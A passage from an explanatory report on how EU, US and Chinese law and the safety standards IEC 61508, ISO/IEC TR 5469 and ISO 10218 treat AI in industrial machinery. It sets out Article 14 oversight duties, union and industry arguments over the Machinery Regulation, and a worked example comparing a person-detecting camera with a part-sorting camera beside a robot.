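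Regulation 2026/1744 also redefined a safety component as one whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. The maker determines the intended purpose. Legislators explained that systems meant only for optimising performance, for convenience or for quality control unrelated to safety do not perform a safety function. Liveline's controllers would therefore normally fall outside the definition. If a controller's failure could overheat the plastic and start a fire, its classification would depend on whether the separate temperature switch removes the danger.

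### Human oversight under Article 14

Article 14 of the AI Act is the closest thing in European law to a general rule on supervising learned systems. The amended text, which the European Commission publishes online as *Article 14*, requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Makers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the user to put in place, or do both. The measures should suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting.

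Under Article 14, the people in charge must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, watch for anomalies and interpret its output correctly. They must be free to disregard or reverse that output, and able to stop the system in a safe state. The maker must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias. If the people in charge can really do these things, a maker could satisfy Article 14 with advice, approval, override or exception.

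Some of these requirements are harder to meet than their wording suggests. In the chocolate experiments, people who saw a box in the wrong place often rejected a correct verdict. A warning about over-relying on computers might have made them reject more. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, concludes that the Act focuses on makers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A factory decides how many recommendations an employee must review in a morning, and no software feature can give that employee more time.

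A safe halt depends on the machine as well as the software, and there is no simple way to stop an extruder full of hot plastic safely. Nobody can correct a system's decision, either, when it has only half a second to stop a robot, so effective oversight has to mean testing the system regularly, examining its near misses and taking it out of service when its performance worsens.

### Unions, manufacturers and the wait until 2028

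In Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation argue that workers need legally enforceable duties on testing, traceability and oversight. Standards can explain how to meet such duties but cannot create them. Ståhl and Romani give the hypothetical example of a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker, so the emergency brake never engages, and no record shows whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was to blame. They add that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplicate paperwork, so removing machinery from its direct rules was an avoidable risk.

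industriAll Europe, which represents workers in mining, manufacturing and energy, sees the move as part of a longer retreat. According to the federation, negotiations over the 2023 Machinery Regulation had already cut the categories that need independent assessment from 25 to six. Before the 2026 agreement, industriAll Europe's *Urgent concerns regarding the Digital AI Omnibus* (2026) asked for a binding guarantee that protection would not fall, an assessment of the effect on workers' safety, and evidence that the old arrangement burdened manufacturers disproportionately. The duty to keep protection consistent with the AI Act goes some way towards the guarantee.

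Manufacturers object to a separate AI assessment because it would make them prove the same thing twice. About 98% of companies in the machinery sector are small or medium-sized, and the extra assessment would take engineers whom a small firm needs for other work. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), from the digital industry's trade association, estimates that a typical smaller company would save up to €600,000 in the first year without it. A single assessment of the whole machine could also reveal problems that separate files on the AI and the robot would not, because whether a camera makes a robot safe depends on the robot's brakes, fence and speed. The Machinery Regulation already requires an assessment of how such parts interact.

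The machinery industry also worried that rules would arrive before anyone knew how to meet them. CECIMO, which represents Europe's machine-tool builders, asked for a delay in *Simplification priorities for the Digital Omnibus* (2025) because harmonised standards for high-risk AI were unlikely before the end of 2026. Hartmut Rauen of VDMA, the German machinery association, said in Plasticportal.eu's *VDMA calls on the EU to reduce bureaucracy* that the AI Act was causing uncertainty and delaying the adoption of industrial AI.

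The cost estimates are inconclusive. *Q&A zur industriellen KI und Merger im AI Omnibus* (2026), from the German electrical industry association ZVEI, cites a Commission estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 in extra costs where a company can build on systems it already has. ZVEI thinks the real costs are higher. The top of that range is about a fifteenth of DIGITALEUROPE's figure of €600,000, probably because the two count different things. DIGITALEUROPE's figure also assumes duplication, whereas the AI Act let companies fold its requirements into their existing procedures. It is hard to know how much duplication would have remained in practice, because the duties never took effect.

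That also weakens the unions' argument about a gap. Under the original AI Act, the duties for products would have started in August 2027. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to August 2028 for every product, including those still in Section A. Workers therefore lose at most a year, because of the postponement rather than the move of machinery. The risk from the move begins on 2 August 2028, when the duties for Section A products will start automatically, while those for machinery depend on the Commission having finished its work.

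Until then, several protections apply:

- The 2006 directive covers new machines until 20 January 2027, and the Machinery Regulation covers them afterwards. Its independent assessment, movement limits and decision records do not have to wait for the delegated act.
- Manufacturers may use harmonised standards written for the AI Act to show that high-risk AI in a machine complies. This helps only once such standards exist.
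- Risk assessments still have to follow current technical standards. Taylor Wessing (2026), a law firm, adds that manufacturers must also consider the state of science and technology if they want to avoid liability.
- Employers keep their duties under national workplace law.

The Machinery Regulation sets limits and requires records for evolving machines, so Ståhl and Romani go too far in writing that it has no equivalent AI-specific obligations. They are right that it sets no standard for the quality of training data. The records are also of limited use to the forklift driver in their example, because the Regulation requires them only so that a national authority can check compliance and gives workers and safety representatives no right to see them.

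Both sides fear an unclear result. During the negotiations, VDMA said it would rather keep the original provisions than accept a halfway solution. Whether the final law is a halfway solution depends on a delegated act that the Commission still has to deliver.

### Advice from nine security agencies

The principles that CISA and eight partner agencies published in December 2025 are more specific about control than any of these laws, but they are voluntary. The nine agencies come from the United States, Australia, Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They wrote the principles for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems, though much of the advice would also suit a factory.

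CISA and its partners advise operators to limit active control by AI without a person in the loop, because of both safety and delays. This advice is hard to combine with their warning that problems can escalate before operators become aware of them. If a fault develops faster than the operator can react, involving the operator helps only if the process waits for a response. For AI that updates control logic, the agencies suggest using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state as triggers for a person to step in. This kind of supervision by exception works only as well as the chosen thresholds.

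The agencies prefer to push data out of the control network, so that an AI system elsewhere can use it without a permanent connection back in. For data going to business networks, they recommend one-way transfer. This protects the line from an attacker who gets into the cloud service, but it also rules out sending setpoints from there, so a twin in the cloud would become a digital shadow. A learned controller on an edge computer inside the control network could still adjust the extruder while copies of its readings went out. The plant could bring in new models as checked deliveries instead of keeping a connection open.

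In a table of risks, the agencies advise that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions, because it may not be reliable enough to make critical industrial decisions independently and can invent plausible but false information. Language models have improved a great deal since then, but a safety function needs a demonstrated failure rate, which general ability does not provide. The agencies also warn that giving false information to human decision-makers can lead to unsafe conditions. An agent that only writes fault reports could therefore still contribute to an accident if an engineer acts on a wrong report.

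In the agencies' view, people remain responsible for functional safety. The agencies recommend that plants add the ways an AI system can fail, and how to bypass it, to their existing safety procedures. They also expect operators to know how the number of false alarms from a system compares with the number of real events. That comparison showed that only 9% of the extruder's alarms were genuine.

### Standards written for software that people can inspect

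Functional-safety standards rely on engineers specifying what software should do and then checking that it does it. This is difficult with a learned component, because its behaviour comes partly from data. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard that defines the SIL grades, hardly mentions such components. One table of software techniques lists artificial intelligence for correcting faults and marks it "not recommended" at SIL 2 and above. An engineer who uses it anyway has to justify the choice. The entry covers fault correction, so it does not settle whether a neural network may be used to recognise people. IEC was still drafting the next edition in 2025.

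ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report from 2024, deals with the subject directly. It describes the options and sets no requirements, so a manufacturer cannot comply with it in the way one complies with a standard. Its most useful idea is to classify AI by its relation to the safety function. The extruder and its surroundings give an example of each main category:

| Use of AI | Example |
|---|---|
| Part of the safety function | A camera that stops a robot when a person approaches |
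| A tool for developing the safety function | A program that suggests test cases for an interlock |
| Outside the safety function, but able to affect it | A learned controller that often pushes the barrel towards 260 °C, so that the plant needs the interlock more often |
| Separated well enough to have no effect | A program that forecasts demand for door seals |

The report also classifies AI technologies by whether existing safety standards are enough to develop and check them. The standards are enough for some AI, but engineers have to find additional methods for other AI, and no known set of methods is sufficient for the rest. ISO and IEC then began work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to turn these ideas into requirements. In December 2025, CISA found that international AI standards were still broadly aimed at office computing rather than industrial control.

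The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporates earlier guidance on people and robots sharing a workspace and adds cybersecurity requirements. It has no separate rules for learned components. A robot's safety functions must reach the required reliability whatever software plans its movements. This suits a robot that learns its paths but has a conventional safety system. It gives little guidance on building the safety system itself from a neural network.

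### American and Chinese rules

The United States has no workplace standard specifically for robots or for AI in factories. Employers have to follow general rules from the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which apply whatever software runs the machine. These rules require guarding that protects people from moving parts, and lockout during servicing. Minor, routine work during production is exempt from lockout if other measures protect people effectively. If workers cleared jams under that exception with only a camera running a learned model to stop the robot, their employer would have to show that the camera protected them effectively.

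OSHA's process safety rule goes further on human oversight. It covers plants with large quantities of dangerous chemicals, typically including those with more than 10,000 pounds of flammable gas. Employers must assess the effect on safety and train the affected operators before changing a process's technology, equipment or procedures. They must also give operators refresher training at least every three years. A butadiene column like the one at Yokkaichi would probably fall under the rule in the United States, and switching from manual to learned control would be a change in technology. The rule does not require operators to practise running the column by hand, but an employer could include that in the refresher training.

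China has adopted much of the same international material. Its GB/T 20438, from 2017, follows the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, which barely covers learned components. The "T" marks a recommended standard, whereas China issued its robot-safety standard, GB 11291, as mandatory. The part of GB 11291 on robot systems follows the 2011 edition of ISO 10218. These Chinese standards therefore add little on learned safety functions to the older international ones.

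### One camera that stops a robot and one that sorts parts

Suppose a factory installs two cameras beside a new robot, both connected to the same edge computer. One detects approaching people and stops the robot. The other selects a bin for each part.

| | Camera that stops the robot | Camera that sorts parts |
|---|---|---|
| Safety function | Yes | No |
| Independent assessment in the EU | Always, if its behaviour evolves | Not on account of the camera |
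| Records the EU requires | Software versions for five years; safety decisions for one year if its behaviour evolves | None for its sorting decisions |
| AI duties due by August 2028 | Yes, if it needs independent assessment | No |
| Category in ISO/IEC TR 5469 | Part of the safety function | Usually separate from it |
| US workplace rules | The employer has to show that people are protected | The robot still needs guarding |

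Although its purpose is to sort, the sorting camera would count as a safety component if a wrong classification made the robot throw a heavy part out of its cell, because the camera's failure would then endanger people.

The camera that stops the robot is harder to classify if its network no longer changes after delivery and a regulator decides that it is not self-evolving. Person-detecting devices sold as separate products are among those that makers may assess themselves, but only if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk organisation EUROGIP, reported in August that no harmonised standards on AI were yet available under the Regulation. For now, the maker would therefore need an independent assessor.

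If a robot manufacturer builds the same camera into its own robot and never sells it separately, the camera appears to fall outside that list, and the manufacturer could assess it itself. The AI duties due in 2028 depend on independent assessment, so they would not apply to this camera either. The general requirements would still apply, including one that errors in the control logic must not lead to hazards. But the protection workers get from an outside check would depend on whether the manufacturer sells the camera separately, rather than on how well the camera recognises people.

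How the manufacturer sells the detector does not change how far a person walks before the robot stops. At 1.6 metres a second, a person covers almost a metre if the camera's software takes 0.1 seconds and the robot takes another 0.5 seconds to stop. Sending the pictures to a cloud service and waiting for the result would add 0.3 to 0.8 seconds, or another 0.5 to 1.3 metres, so the detector should run on the edge computer.

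Reliability is the greater obstacle. The Machinery Regulation requires a protective device to stop the machine if a component fails, but a network that fails to detect a person may otherwise be working normally. Suppose people approach the robot 20 times in an eight-hour shift and the camera detects them 99.9% of the time. That accuracy would be excellent for sorting parts, but the camera would miss a person about once every 50 shifts. If the risk assessment required SIL 2, the camera could fail dangerously at most once in a million hours, or once in 2.5 million approaches at this rate of use. Demonstrating this by observation alone, with 95% confidence, would take 7.5 million approaches without a miss, or more than 340 years with one robot running around the clock.

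A manufacturer can avoid most of this by using a certified laser scanner to stop the robot and a camera to slow it down earlier. The scanner protects people even if the camera fails to detect them, and the camera mainly saves production time by reducing the number of full stops. The manufacturer should also keep that camera separate from the sorting system, because if one network did both jobs, an update meant to help it recognise a new part could also change how the robot reacts to a person.
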